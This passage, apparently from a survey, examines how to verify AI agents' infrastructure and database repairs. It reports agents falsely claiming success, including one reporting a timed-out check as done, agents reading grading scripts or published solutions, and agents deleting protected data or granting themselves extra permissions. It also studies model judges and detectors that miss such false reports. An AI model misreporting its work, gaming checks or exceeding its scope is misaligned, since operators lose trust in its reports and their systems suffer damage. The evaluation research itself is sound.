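Tian and colleagues treat an alert as compatible with a fault if it occurs while the fault is active and concerns a service that the fault can affect. In the three applications, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault. For example, when six faults are active in a shop whose components call one another, slow checkouts could come from the payment, cart or shipping component.

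This can cause an alert-based check to accept a failed repair or reject a successful one. One of the benchmark's alerts goes off when more than 10% of requests at the application's entry point fail. Suppose a payment fault causes 8% of requests to fail and a catalogue fault causes another 6%, 14% in total. An agent makes a useless change to the payment component. The benchmark then removes the catalogue fault, the error rate falls to 8%, and the alert clears, so the check accepts a repair that did nothing.

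Now suppose the payment fault causes 12% of requests to fail and the catalogue fault causes 11%. The agent repairs the payment component perfectly, but 11% of requests still fail, so the alert stays active and the check rejects a good repair.

Coincidences of the first kind must be common in this benchmark. If faults last eight minutes on average and six are active at a time, the benchmark removes about 6/8 = 0.75 faults per minute, or 2.25 in the three minutes after any action. If the removals come at random, the probability of at least one in that time is 1 − exp(−2.25), or 89%. So something in the application usually gets better soon after the agent acts, whatever the agent did. New faults also keep arriving, so something else often gets worse.

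A check specific to one fault, such as a test payment that doesn't use the catalogue, avoids much of this confusion, but choosing the check requires diagnosing the fault.

### Counting degraded requests against a no-action run

Tian and colleagues also measure whether users were better off with the agent than without it. They define service degradation D over a run as

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} · q(t) dt

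At time t, e is the share of requests that fail, ℓ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q is the number of requests per second. The integral is roughly the number of requests that failed or were too slow. A request can be both, so the sum may count it twice, and the limit of 1 prevents the total from exceeding the number of requests. The degradation level is then

D with the agent / D in the no-action run

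where both runs use the same application and fault schedule. A level below 100% means that users fared better than with no agent.

For example, suppose a service gets 10 requests a second, and a fault makes 20% of them fail for ten minutes, until the benchmark removes the fault. With no action, 0.2 × 10 × 600 = 1,200 requests fail. The right repair is a rollback, but while it runs, 50% of requests fail for one minute.

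If the agent starts the rollback after four minutes, 480 requests fail before it and 300 during it, for a total of 780 and a degradation level of 65%. If the agent starts it after nine minutes, 1,080 requests fail before it and 300 during it, for a total of 1,380 and a degradation level of 115%. The second rollback is just as correct as the first, but users would have been better off without it. A check at minute 11 would show a healthy service in both cases.

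The ratio describes a whole run, so it can't show which of an agent's actions helped. It also depends on traffic continuing to arrive. If an agent's mistake kept customers from reaching the shop at all, there would be fewer requests to count as degraded.

### Few repairs and an uncertain baseline

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with each of two language models. The tenth, Runbook, is a fixed table of rules that uses no language model. It had the highest repair rate, 2.4%, or about four of the roughly 175 faults in its three runs. Eleven of the 19 combinations repaired no faults. Degradation ranged from 77.4% to 150.5% of the level with no action taken.

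| Method and model | Faults repaired | Degradation level |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook, no model | 2.4% | 111.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3% | 85.6% |
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 150.5% |
| OpsMem, Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 124.3% |
| OpsMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 77.4% |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 92.8% |
| ORBIT, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 98.6% |

The method with the lowest degradation repaired nothing, and Runbook, the method with the most repairs, left users worse off than no action would have. The first result may have occurred because a change can reduce errors for a while without meeting the conditions for a repair. Runbook may have made things worse because most of its 179 actions restarted, rolled back or scaled something without fixing a fault.

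But chance may explain much of the spread. The ORBIT agent never changed the system with either model, so its runs were effectively no-action runs and should have scored 100%, but they averaged 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. With Kimi K2.5, OpsMem carried out only five actions in three runs, yet its level was 124.3%. Either a few of those actions did a lot of damage or the measure varies a lot between runs.

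Wang and colleagues point out that the same injected fault can differ in severity, duration and reach from one run to the next, depending on factors such as other work on the cluster and requests already being retried. Tian and colleagues list as a limitation that each benchmark release has only one no-action recording. If that recording happened to be unusually calm, every agent would look worse than it was. Several no-action runs per application would show how large a difference must be to exceed the normal variation between runs. Without them, a level of 85% is weak evidence that an agent helped.

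The repair rates also don't show what the best current agents can do. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are low-cost models, and the budget was less than $8 per run. The fault rate was deliberately far above that of a normal hour in production. The agents also had little time. Among the combinations that repaired anything, the median repair came between 411 and 786 seconds after the fault began. If fault lengths are spread evenly between four and twelve minutes, 36% of faults end within 411 seconds. The true typical repair time is probably longer, because the median excludes repairs that came too late to count.

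Runs with fewer faults support this reading. Tian and colleagues gave ReAct with Kimi K2.5 only five or ten faults and left each one in place until the end of the run. The agent repaired 50% of them in the five-fault runs and 18.3% in the ten-fault runs, compared with 0.6% in the full benchmark. These runs also differed in other ways, including how often the agent started work, so the improvement doesn't come from the lower load alone. But recoveries are easier to attribute to the agent in these runs, because no faults were removed on a schedule while it was working.

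### Two rollbacks of the same kind of fault

Two of the runs contained a bad image tag. The tag specifies which version of a packaged program Kubernetes downloads, and the new pods can't start if the tag is bad. The right repair is to roll back the Deployment.

In Online Boutique, the fault hit the checkout component at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts correctly, identified the component and rolled it back at minute 65. The symptom check was passing again by minute 70 and kept passing until the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72, so the repair counted.

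In Astronomy Shop, Claude Code also identified the right service. It first made two configuration changes that didn't help and tried a third that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It reached the correct rollback at minute 52, but the repair did not count because the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

Keep-agent succeeded with only about two minutes to spare. If the fault had remained and Claude Code's rollback had also needed up to five minutes to take effect, the rollback might have succeeded by minute 57. The benchmark's scoring correctly excluded the recovery from the rollback's results, but that isn't evidence that the rollback was wrong. An operator who looked only at minute 60 would have wrongly credited the rollback with a recovery that the scheduled removal of the fault had caused.

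Keep-agent's case is convincing because a bad tag normally stays bad until someone changes it, not just because of the timing. If the change record shows that only the agent changed the tag, and the pods then start, other explanations are unlikely. A targeted check and a change record can therefore support a causal claim when the fault can't disappear by itself. They give much weaker support when the fault is a slow network or an overloaded processor, which can recover without any change.

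A late rollback can also do harm. The benchmark's rollback tool returns a Deployment to its previous version, so if a colleague has just corrected the tag, the agent could restore the bad one and bring the failure back. Rereading the tag immediately before acting would usually let the agent avoid this.

### Untreated groups in production

Operators can't replay a production failure without the repair, but they can sometimes repair only part of a system and compare it with the rest. Canary rollouts already work this way. Google's *Canarying Releases* uses "canary" for the part that receives the change and "control" for the rest. It warns against comparing the same system before and after a change, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements.

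Engineers testing a release usually check whether the canary is worse than the control. ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's tool for this doesn't try to establish whether the canary is healthy in absolute terms. After a repair, they can check whether the repaired part is better than the rest. Suppose 8% of requests fail on all 20 pods of a component, and an agent repairs four of them. If the rate falls to 1% on those four and stays near 8% on the other 16, the repair probably worked. If it falls to 1% on all 20, something else may have ended the failure.

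The comparison needs separate measurements for each group. In Google's example, a release that fails 20% of its requests but receives 5% of the traffic raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point. A good repair can be just as hard to see in the overall rate. If a service fails 20% of its requests, a perfect repair covering 5% of the traffic lowers the overall rate only to 19%.

The treated group must also be large enough and receive varied enough traffic to represent the whole service. Each measurement should cover a period no longer than the test, so that it leaves out failures from before the test.

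Isolation is the hardest requirement to meet. The two groups often share a database or network, so a change to one can affect the other. In a retry storm, repairing half of the pods may relieve the shared database enough for the other half to recover too. The groups would then look the same, and a repair that worked would fail the comparison. Google recommends also checking absolute measures, such as whether the service meets its performance target. Here they would show that the service had recovered, but not why.

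Leaving part of a service broken also means that some requests keep failing. With 1,000 payments a minute, keeping 10% of the traffic on pods that fail 8% of requests results in about eight failed payments a minute, or 40 over five minutes. That may be acceptable for a doubtful repair that the agent wants to apply everywhere. It would be hard to justify in a complete outage, although a team that repairs pods one after another gets a short comparison without delaying the repair.

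Operators can compare repair policies over many failures instead of judging single repairs. Past records are a poor basis for this, because the choice of repair depends on the machine's condition. If an agent reboots machines with mild problems and replaces those with severe ones, reboots will look more effective than they are. Zhang, Yao and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning machines to the old repair policy or the new one. Each machine kept its policy throughout, since an earlier repair can affect the next failure. Average downtime was 53% lower across 802 failures under the new policy than across 845 under the old one. They judged that choosing individual repairs at random on a large scale would be too expensive and disruptive.

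*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for hardware repairs at Google. A new diagnosis system handled a random 50% of the machines with H100 chips and 20% of those with Google's own TPU chips, while the existing rules handled the rest. Average repair time fell by 18.3% for the H100 machines (standard error 7.6 points) and 16.1% for the TPU machines (2.6 points), so the H100 figure is much less certain.

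Neither trial had an untreated group, so they show which policy was better but not how many machines would have recovered without repair. They also don't show what fixed a particular machine. Wen and colleagues note that if technicians remove and reconnect several parts at once and the machine then works, it's hard to tell which part was at fault. An agent that changes three settings in one step creates the same problem.

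Where the harm is small, one group can be left entirely untreated. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects and corrects misbehaviour by coding agents. For a random share of live traffic, the system detected misbehaviour but did not correct it. It found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks in that group and 15.14% in the corrected group. Without the untreated group, nobody could have known whether 15.14% was an improvement. The 3.5-point difference is less certain than a test that treats all checks as independent would suggest, because repeated checks of the same session are not independent.

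Some repairs can't be applied to only some pods. The payment Service has a single `targetPort`, so correcting it changes the route for every customer. But a team can create a second, temporary Service that selects the same pods, still forwards to port 9367, and receives only test payments. If these fail while payments through the corrected Service succeed, the wrong port was still enough to break payments at the time of the repair. This test doesn't require leaving any customer on the wrong port.

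## InfraBench: a status that read "approved" while the fault remained

Most of the checks described so far involve reading a setting, measuring traffic or sending a test request. An operator can also read a status field, where a person or another program has recorded a verdict. This is quicker, but the verdict may be out of date.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 12 infrastructure tasks, including one from a real incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server no longer matched the record that other machines used to decide whether to trust it, and clients could not get their data. Some agents saw that the server was "approved" and stopped, although the mismatch remained.

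### A rebuilt server and an old key

The centre used Pelican, open-source software that gives researchers access to many institutions' data through one system, called a federation. According to Pelican's overview, an Origin is a server that makes one institution's data available. A Registry records which Origins belong to the federation. A Director sends each client to a server that can supply the requested file, usually a Cache, which can fetch the file from the Origin.

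Anyone could set up a server and claim to hold another institution's data, so each Origin has to prove its identity. It keeps a private key secret and gives the Registry the matching public key. The Origin typically uses its private key to sign access tokens, which grant access to its files. Other services then check the signature against the public key in the Registry, as Pelican's reference page for the Registry explains.

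According to Pelican's *Managing Administrator Credentials*, a server that finds no private key when it starts generates a new one. A rebuilt host therefore signs with a key that isn't in the Registry unless someone has copied the old key across. Gao and colleagues report only that the host's new identity no longer matched the Registry, but a replaced key would explain the mismatch.

A full repair had to make the host and the Registry agree again, restore the cache and routing services that depended on them, and close the incident record. It also had to leave the rest of the federation working.

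### Fifteen checks and three incomplete repairs

Gao and colleagues recreated the incident on virtual machines and gave it to 18 combinations of agent and model, three times each. A program then ran 15 checks, which distinguished three kinds of incomplete repair. Gao and colleagues did not run an anomaly detector, so the last column of the table is a judgement about what a detector would probably have found.

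| What the agent did | What remained wrong | Check that catches it | Would anomaly detection notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "approved" and stopped | The Registry still held the old trust record | Compare the host's key with the Registry's | Probably, because downloads stay far below normal |
| Corrected the trust record but cut off a peer | Another server was unreachable | Contact the peer, and download a file as a client would | Probably, if the peer normally carries traffic |
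| Restored service and left the incident marked open | The marker was still there | Read the marker | Probably not, because the service behaves normally |

A test download would also catch the first mistake. A file that nobody has requested recently is a better test than a popular one, because a Cache may still hold a copy of the popular file and deliver it without contacting the Origin.

In the second case, the test download failed although the agent had repaired the trust record correctly. If the download had been the only check, the agent might have concluded that its repair was wrong and undone it. The separate checks on the key and the peer show that the agent should keep the repair and reconnect the peer.

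The third mistake was by far the most common. The best attempts usually passed 14 of the 15 checks and missed only the marker. Only one of 54 attempts, by Grok 4.5 with Cursor CLI, cleared it. Researchers could download their data again, so the repair worked in the ordinary sense. But an open marker may lead the next shift to investigate a problem that no longer exists.

Such a uniform failure could also mean that the agents didn't know what the operators expected. Gao and colleagues keep the grading instructions hidden and don't quote the wording of the task, so it's unclear how plainly the agents were told to close the incident. If they weren't told, this check measures whether an agent can guess a local custom.

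### What an "approved" status can show

According to Pelican's *Serving a Federation*, the operators of a Registry can require an administrator to approve each new Origin before the Director can send it requests. The "approved" status would still be accurate after the host was rebuilt, since the administrator did approve that Origin. But the status shows whether the Origin may join the federation, while the repair depended on whether the Origin's current key matched the registered one.

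A status field is therefore indirect evidence. Its reliability depends on what information went into it, when someone last updated it, and whether it would be different if the repair had failed. An operator can often check the last point by reading the status before the repair. If it already reads "approved" while clients are blocked, it can't show that a later repair worked.

Probability shows why. If a status has the probability a of reading "approved" after a successful repair and b after a failed one, seeing it multiplies the odds that the repair worked by

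a / b

When the status is "approved" in both cases, a and b are both 1, so the odds don't change however many times the agent reads it.

Pelican's instructions for replacing a key use a more direct check. The administrator adds the new key, downloads the list of registered public keys and confirms that the new one is there. After removing the old key, the administrator downloads the list again to confirm that it has gone. Pelican scans for added and removed keys only every 60 seconds, so the administrator waits and retries if the new key is missing. An agent that checked only once, ten seconds after a correct change, could wrongly conclude that the change had failed. Even a correct list doesn't show that the Cache and Director are delivering files again.

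Agents made a similar mistake with Ceph, a system that spreads stored data over many machines. In one task, they could correct the visible rules for placing data but leave in place a hidden setting that limited how fast individual devices recovered. The cluster's health improved, but the repair was incomplete. Fifteen of the 18 combinations left hidden configuration entries of this kind in at least one attempt. Gao and colleagues attribute this and the other common failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success.

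Reading the underlying data instead of a status can do harm. In another task, agents had to recover a SQLite database from its write-ahead log, a file that holds recent changes before SQLite merges them into the main database. Opening the database could trigger that merge and discard the pages needed for the recovery. This mistake occurred at least once in 13 of the 18 combinations. An agent should copy such evidence before running any check that might change it.

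### Healthy for one observer and broken for another

In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues use the term for subtle underlying faults, as distinct from fail-stop failures, in which a component stops working. They argue that a key feature of gray failure is differential observability, meaning that a system's failure detectors may not detect a problem even when it is harming applications. Their evidence comes from production cloud systems, unlike most of the evidence on automated repairs.

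AWS's *Gray failures*, an older guide from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of three applications that use the same system and measure average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The system's monitor tracks the overall average, which is 53, and reacts only above 60. If the first application slows to 70 milliseconds, the overall average rises to just under 60, so the monitor does nothing. But that application's responses now take 40% longer, which may be enough to make its requests time out.

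This gets worse as more applications share the system. Suppose n applications send equal amounts of traffic, the healthy average is h and the limit is L. One application can then slow down by up to

n · (L − h)

before the overall average exceeds the limit. With three applications, a healthy average of 53 and a limit of 60, that is 21 milliseconds. With a hundred, it is 700. An outcome check on the overall average can therefore accept a repair that leaves one customer with a nearly unusable service. Checking each customer separately avoids this, at the cost of more false rejections.

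A partial repair can even turn an obvious failure into a gray one. Suppose all three applications have slowed to 90 milliseconds, and an agent's repair brings two of them back to normal but leaves the first at 70. The average falls from 90 to just under 60 and the alert clears, so the monitor no longer detects the problem that the first application still has.

It also matters where a check runs. In a second example from AWS, servers in several data centre zones use one database, and a network fault makes some of the connections from one zone fail. The servers pass their status checks, and the load balancer and the database service report no problem. A test request from another zone would pass too, and even one from the affected zone might. If 10% of connections from that zone fail at random, a single test passes 90% of the time, and it takes 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least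 one failure (0.9^29 is about 5%).

The agents that cut off a peer in the Pelican task could have encountered the same problem. The rebuilt host had the right key and its service could run normally, so the repair would have passed a check there, but a client whose request depended on the peer still got no data. It is therefore safest to test as a client, through the same Director and Cache that a researcher would use.

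### Under load, after a restart and at teardown

InfraBench divides its checks into four stages. The first compares the system before and after the agent's work. Live checks apply sustained load or repeated probes to find problems that develop gradually. Restart checks serve the same purpose as in Incident-Arena. Teardown checks look for resources and traces of the incident that the agent should have removed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks cover these stages unevenly, and some tasks don't include all four.

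The average score per combination ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. The best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, got a perfect result in 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%). Six of its eight imperfect attempts were on the two tasks that all the cleanup results came from.

| Kind of check | Checks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: the service works and its data is consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
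| Durability: the repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup: no stale settings or incident records remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

These rates come from different tasks, so they can't be multiplied as if they were successive stages of one repair. There is no separate rate for checks under load. The cleanup rate depends heavily on how many checks each task has. Agents passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks in a task about the job scheduler Slurm and 1 of 54 in the Pelican task. That works out at eight checks per attempt for Slurm and one for Pelican. Weighting the two tasks equally would give a rate of about 23%.

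A list of checks can find only what its author thought of, and a single line can change the result. InfraBench gives more weight to checks that fewer attempts pass. For a check passed by a share p of attempts, the weight is

w = (1 − p) + 0.1

Only one of the 54 attempts passed the marker check, so its weight is 1.08, compared with 0.1 for a check that every attempt passes. Eleven of the 18 combinations averaged 0.50 on the Pelican task, probably because each of their three attempts failed only the marker check. If so, removing that check would have raised the number of perfect attempts from 1 to at least 34 out of 54, with no change to the repairs themselves.

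The weights help tell agents apart, but they don't reflect how much a failure matters. Failing to restore downloads would hurt researchers far more than leaving a marker behind. An operator deciding whether to accept a repair needs weights based on harm, or a short list of conditions that must all hold.

The scores also need some caution because a few agents looked for the grading material. One combination ran the grading script and read its results, and another twice downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues disclose this but keep the affected scores. Most of these actions occurred in the SQLite task, so they cast less doubt on the Pelican results.

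### Repairing a database without damaging it

In databases, the side effects of a repair can be permanent. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 scenarios in live PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. Human database administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system did so in 17.9%.

In DBA-Bench, a repair counted as safe if the database measurably recovered or the fault was gone, and the agent also respected a set of safety constraints. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes these constraints as safety penalties and mentions classes of scope violation, meaning actions beyond what the task called for. The paper's own list of mistakes draws partly on these classes and includes dropping a table, changing too many rows and granting oneself extra permissions. Fu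 and colleagues record in their comparison of benchmarks that DBA-Bench checks for damage or changes outside the repair and doesn't rely on a language model to judge success. They found no second check after a wait or a restart. A safe repair therefore did none of the damage that DBA-Bench looks for, but it might not have lasted.

The eight automated systems made 848 runs. They diagnosed the fault correctly in 32.7% of runs, achieved the required outcome in 19.6%, and did so safely in 12.4%. About 166 runs therefore achieved the outcome, and about 105 of those were safe. An outcome check alone would have accepted the other 61 or so repairs, 37% of those that passed, even though they broke a safety constraint.

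The gap between people and agents is far too large to be chance. The best system made 19 safe repairs out of 106, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 12 to 26%, still far below the administrators' 99. The exact score is less informative than the gap, because each system attempted each scenario only once and newer models have appeared since July 2026.

Outcome checks and most anomaly detectors would miss some damage. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models ordinary tasks on several kinds of database and recorded 392 trials in which protected data was permanently lost. In 215 of them, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. One task told the agents to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. Since the application didn't use the backup, customers could still place orders and response times would stay normal. The loss would matter only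 when someone needed to restore the orders.

To find damage without predicting every form it might take, Kaya and colleagues marked every 50th row of the production data as protected and stored a fingerprint of its original contents. A later comparison shows whether an agent deleted or altered any of these rows. If an agent wrongly deletes k rows at random from a large table, the probability that it misses all the protected ones is about

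(1 − 1/50)^k

For ten rows, the check has an 82% chance of missing the damage. For 100 rows the chance is 13%, and it falls below 5% at 149. Any 50 consecutive rows include a protected one. A team that can't accept losing even ten rows has to compare every row that the repair should have left alone, while allowing for changes that customers make in the meantime.

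## False success: when an agent or another model does the checking

Comparing keys or database rows requires access to the system and a program written to do it. It is easier to accept the agent's own report, or to have another language model read the record of the agent's work and judge whether it succeeded. Both methods can miss a false success, in which the agent reports that a task is complete but the system's state shows that it is not.

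*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common false successes are and how well other models detect them. The tasks came from customer service and personal apps, not IT operations, so the rates don't show how often agents misreport repairs. The reasons the checks failed are more likely than the rates to apply to IT operations.

### Two benchmarks and the 75.8% figure

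In the first benchmark, tau2-bench, agents handle requests such as refunds and flight changes for simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compares the final state of the system with the correct one, and it marked 1,730 of 9,876 runs as failures. To find out what the agents had claimed in these runs, Advani searched their final messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". On this basis, he labelled 616 of the failures (36%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

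Measuring false success on the second benchmark, AppWorld, requires no interpretation of language. Agents use apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and many finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Tests then check what changed in the apps. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them. With the other two designs, 1,879 failed runs ended with a status, and 1,425 of these (75.8%) had the status "success".

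This percentage leaves out the two designs' 1,042 runs that stopped without writing a status. Counting them as failures would lower it to 49%. Someone who receives a report of success needs a different figure, the share of such reports that are false. For these two designs, that was 71% (1,425 of 2,014).

The AppWorld agents used older models such as GPT-4o. Among newer models on tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes varied widely. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

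False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. A second observer may therefore discourage false reports. But telecom was the only domain with a second observer, it had only 15 false successes, and it differed from the other domains in other ways.

### Agents that check their own work

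Command-line tasks are closer to operations. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on such tasks. They used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, replayed the run up to that point, and tested the solution with the benchmark's program. They could then compare the agent's check with the benchmark's result.

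The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs, so reminding them to check would have changed little. When a check reported an error, the error was real 92.7% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and when a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

That last figure is low partly because only about 31% of the first solutions were correct, by the published averages. In SREGym, 78.5% of repairs by Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked. If equally good checks were applied to those repairs, about 90% of the ones that passed would have worked. A check can also be accurate when it runs but still mislead. In Incident-Arena, 11 mistaken reports came after a test write had succeeded just before the fault returned.

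### Why the judges missed false successes

Advani gave five language models a sample of tau2-bench runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each model's score, its AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Judge | Plain question | Checklist | Turn by turn | Final message removed | Full task specification |
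|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.551 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.513 | 0.554 | not tested |

The judge's checklist included verifying that all required tool calls had succeeded and matched the request. On average, this instruction made no difference. Removing the agent's final message helped slightly, which suggests that the message was misleading. The judges gave honest failures a much higher probability of failure than false successes, although both had failed. They seem to have treated confident wording as evidence of completion.

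Advani also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against them. The sample contained only failures, some honestly reported and some not, and the judges were again asked whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always no, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5.

Judges can do much better under simpler conditions. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, wrote correct six-step runs for a simulated support desk, copied them, and inserted one error into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of error left the agent's reply unchanged. A small model that saw only the request and the reply could not distinguish runs with these errors from the matching error-free runs, because the text it saw was identical. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these errors, depending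 on the type, and flagged the error-free runs just as often.

When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 errors that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 error-free runs. However, it flagged only 9 of 50 errors that consisted of an invented promise in the reply. Mohammadi also tested the model by showing it every step but asking only about the reply. It then flagged the errors that left the reply unchanged at a rate 69 percentage points higher than the matching error-free runs, compared with 100 points when it was told to check each step. So an instruction to verify can help if the record contains the error. These runs were short and followed a written procedure, which probably made the errors easier to find than those in tau2-bench.

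Even the full record shows only what the agent looked at. If an agent corrects the payment Service's port but never lists its endpoints, a judge reading the record can't see that a misspelt label has left the Service with no endpoints.

### Detectors that count words

Advani also trained simple detectors on how often words and pairs of words appeared in a run. The detectors scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, and a larger neural network did no better. The detector in the next table takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

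| Share of runs flagged | False successes found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Suppose 700 of 10,000 runs are false successes, about the same share as in the detector's test. If the detector flagged 1,000 runs, it would find about 500 of the false successes, raise 500 false alarms and miss 200. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which runs a person should review, but not good enough for closing incidents automatically.

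Advani reports that the detector found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of review. At a flag rate of 10%, the judge found 13% of them. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. The published rates imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's cases but about 7% of the detector's. When 45% of cases are false successes, flagging 10% of cases can find at most 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the detector's 0.83 and the judge's 0.64 are a better comparison.

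Even the score of 0.83 may partly reflect the mix of tasks. Telecom runs made up 44% of the successes but only 2% of the false successes, so a detector that only recognised telecom conversations would score about 0.71. Detectors trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged only 0.66 to 0.70. After training on 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest detector reached 0.83. An operations team could probably do something similar with its own past repairs, but it would first have to establish from system state which of them had failed.

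The AppWorld detector's score of 0.95 is less relevant because it measures how well the detector separates false successes from honest failures, which the status field already does. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) warn more generally in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that much of the reported performance of such monitors comes from simple regularities, such as failed runs being longer.

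### A timed-out call reported as done

Mazumder and Lia (2026) describe AgentCheck, which records an agent's run and then replays it with one tool response changed. In one example, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B called a tool to check whether the schedule for a recurring job was valid. In the normal run, the tool returned an answer and the agent reported it. In the replay, AgentCheck made the call time out. The agent received no answer but reported that the schedule was valid and that it had created the job.

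Mazumder and Lia then added an automatic retry and replayed the same timeout. The second call returned the real answer, and the run passed. Across ten timeout scenarios, retrying raised the number of passes from three to ten.

A judge who saw only the final message could not tell that the agent had made up the result. The full record shows the timeout but not the missing answer, so the only way to find out is to ask the system again. Repeating the call was safe here because checking a schedule changes nothing. If the call had added two machines to a cluster, the agent should count the machines before retrying, because the first attempt might have worked despite the timeout and a retry could add two more.

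AgentCheck uses fixed rules to decide whether a run passes and uses a model judge only to describe how the agent behaved. On these descriptions, the judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

### What kappa measures

Studies of judges usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

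Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had given the same mix of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance can greatly reduce the measured agreement between two checkers. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a fixed rule with a model judge on whether the record of a run supported the agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed on 75.4% by chance (0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09.

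SREGym's judge did far better. Clark and colleagues had a domain expert label 100 diagnoses, and the judge agreed with the expert on 95 of them, for a kappa of 0.90. It compared each diagnosis with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis named the right component. It did not decide whether repairs had worked, which SREGym's repair oracle tests with a program.

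In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues asked four models to rate runs for suspicious conduct, defined as signs that an agent was trying to pass the checks without properly repairing the system. There were no known answers to compare the ratings with. On the 2,272 runs that all four models rated, agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.12 to 0.67. The ratings did not affect whether a repair passed.

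The lowest kappa was between Claude Opus 5, which flagged 15% of the runs, and GPT-6 Astra, which flagged 68%. At those rates, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.16 even if GPT-6 Astra had flagged every run that Claude Opus 5 did. The two models ranked the runs fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.63, so they disagreed mainly about how suspicious a run must be before it is flagged. SREGym's kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.12 on the other task, therefore doesn't show that SREGym has the better judge.

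High agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right either. Clark and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 as judges of the 100 diagnoses. The two models agreed with each other on 97 (kappa 0.94), but GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on only 85 and Kimi K2.5 on 88. Because each verdict was either pass or fail, these counts mean that GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict as Kimi K2.5 in all 12 cases where Kimi K2.5 disagreed with the expert. A team using one model to check the other would have noticed none of these 12 disagreements. The expert may have been wrong in some of them, but the models' agreement isn't enough to show that.

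### Asking a model or reading the state

The main argument for model judges is scale, because a judge can assess a new kind of task without anyone writing a program for it. A judge can also assess things that programs can't check reliably. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for desktop software in *OpenComputer* and found 17 with such a condition, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. In operations, a judge might assess whether an incident summary explains the failure clearly.

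When a program can read the state directly, it is usually more accurate than a model judge. On 120 desktop tasks, Wei and colleagues' programs matched human reviewers' verdicts on 113, while a model judge that looked at screenshots matched them on 95. One kind of mistake was typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. This is hard to see in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells finds it.

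The programs needed a lot of debugging, though. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues found 76 errors in the programs by comparing their verdicts with those of a language-model judge, and an automatic procedure corrected 68. Before such corrections, the programs' verdicts matched those of human reviewers 85% of the time, only six points more than the judge's did. Afterwards, they matched 94% of the time. So the judge was useful for finding errors in the programs even though its own verdicts were less reliable.

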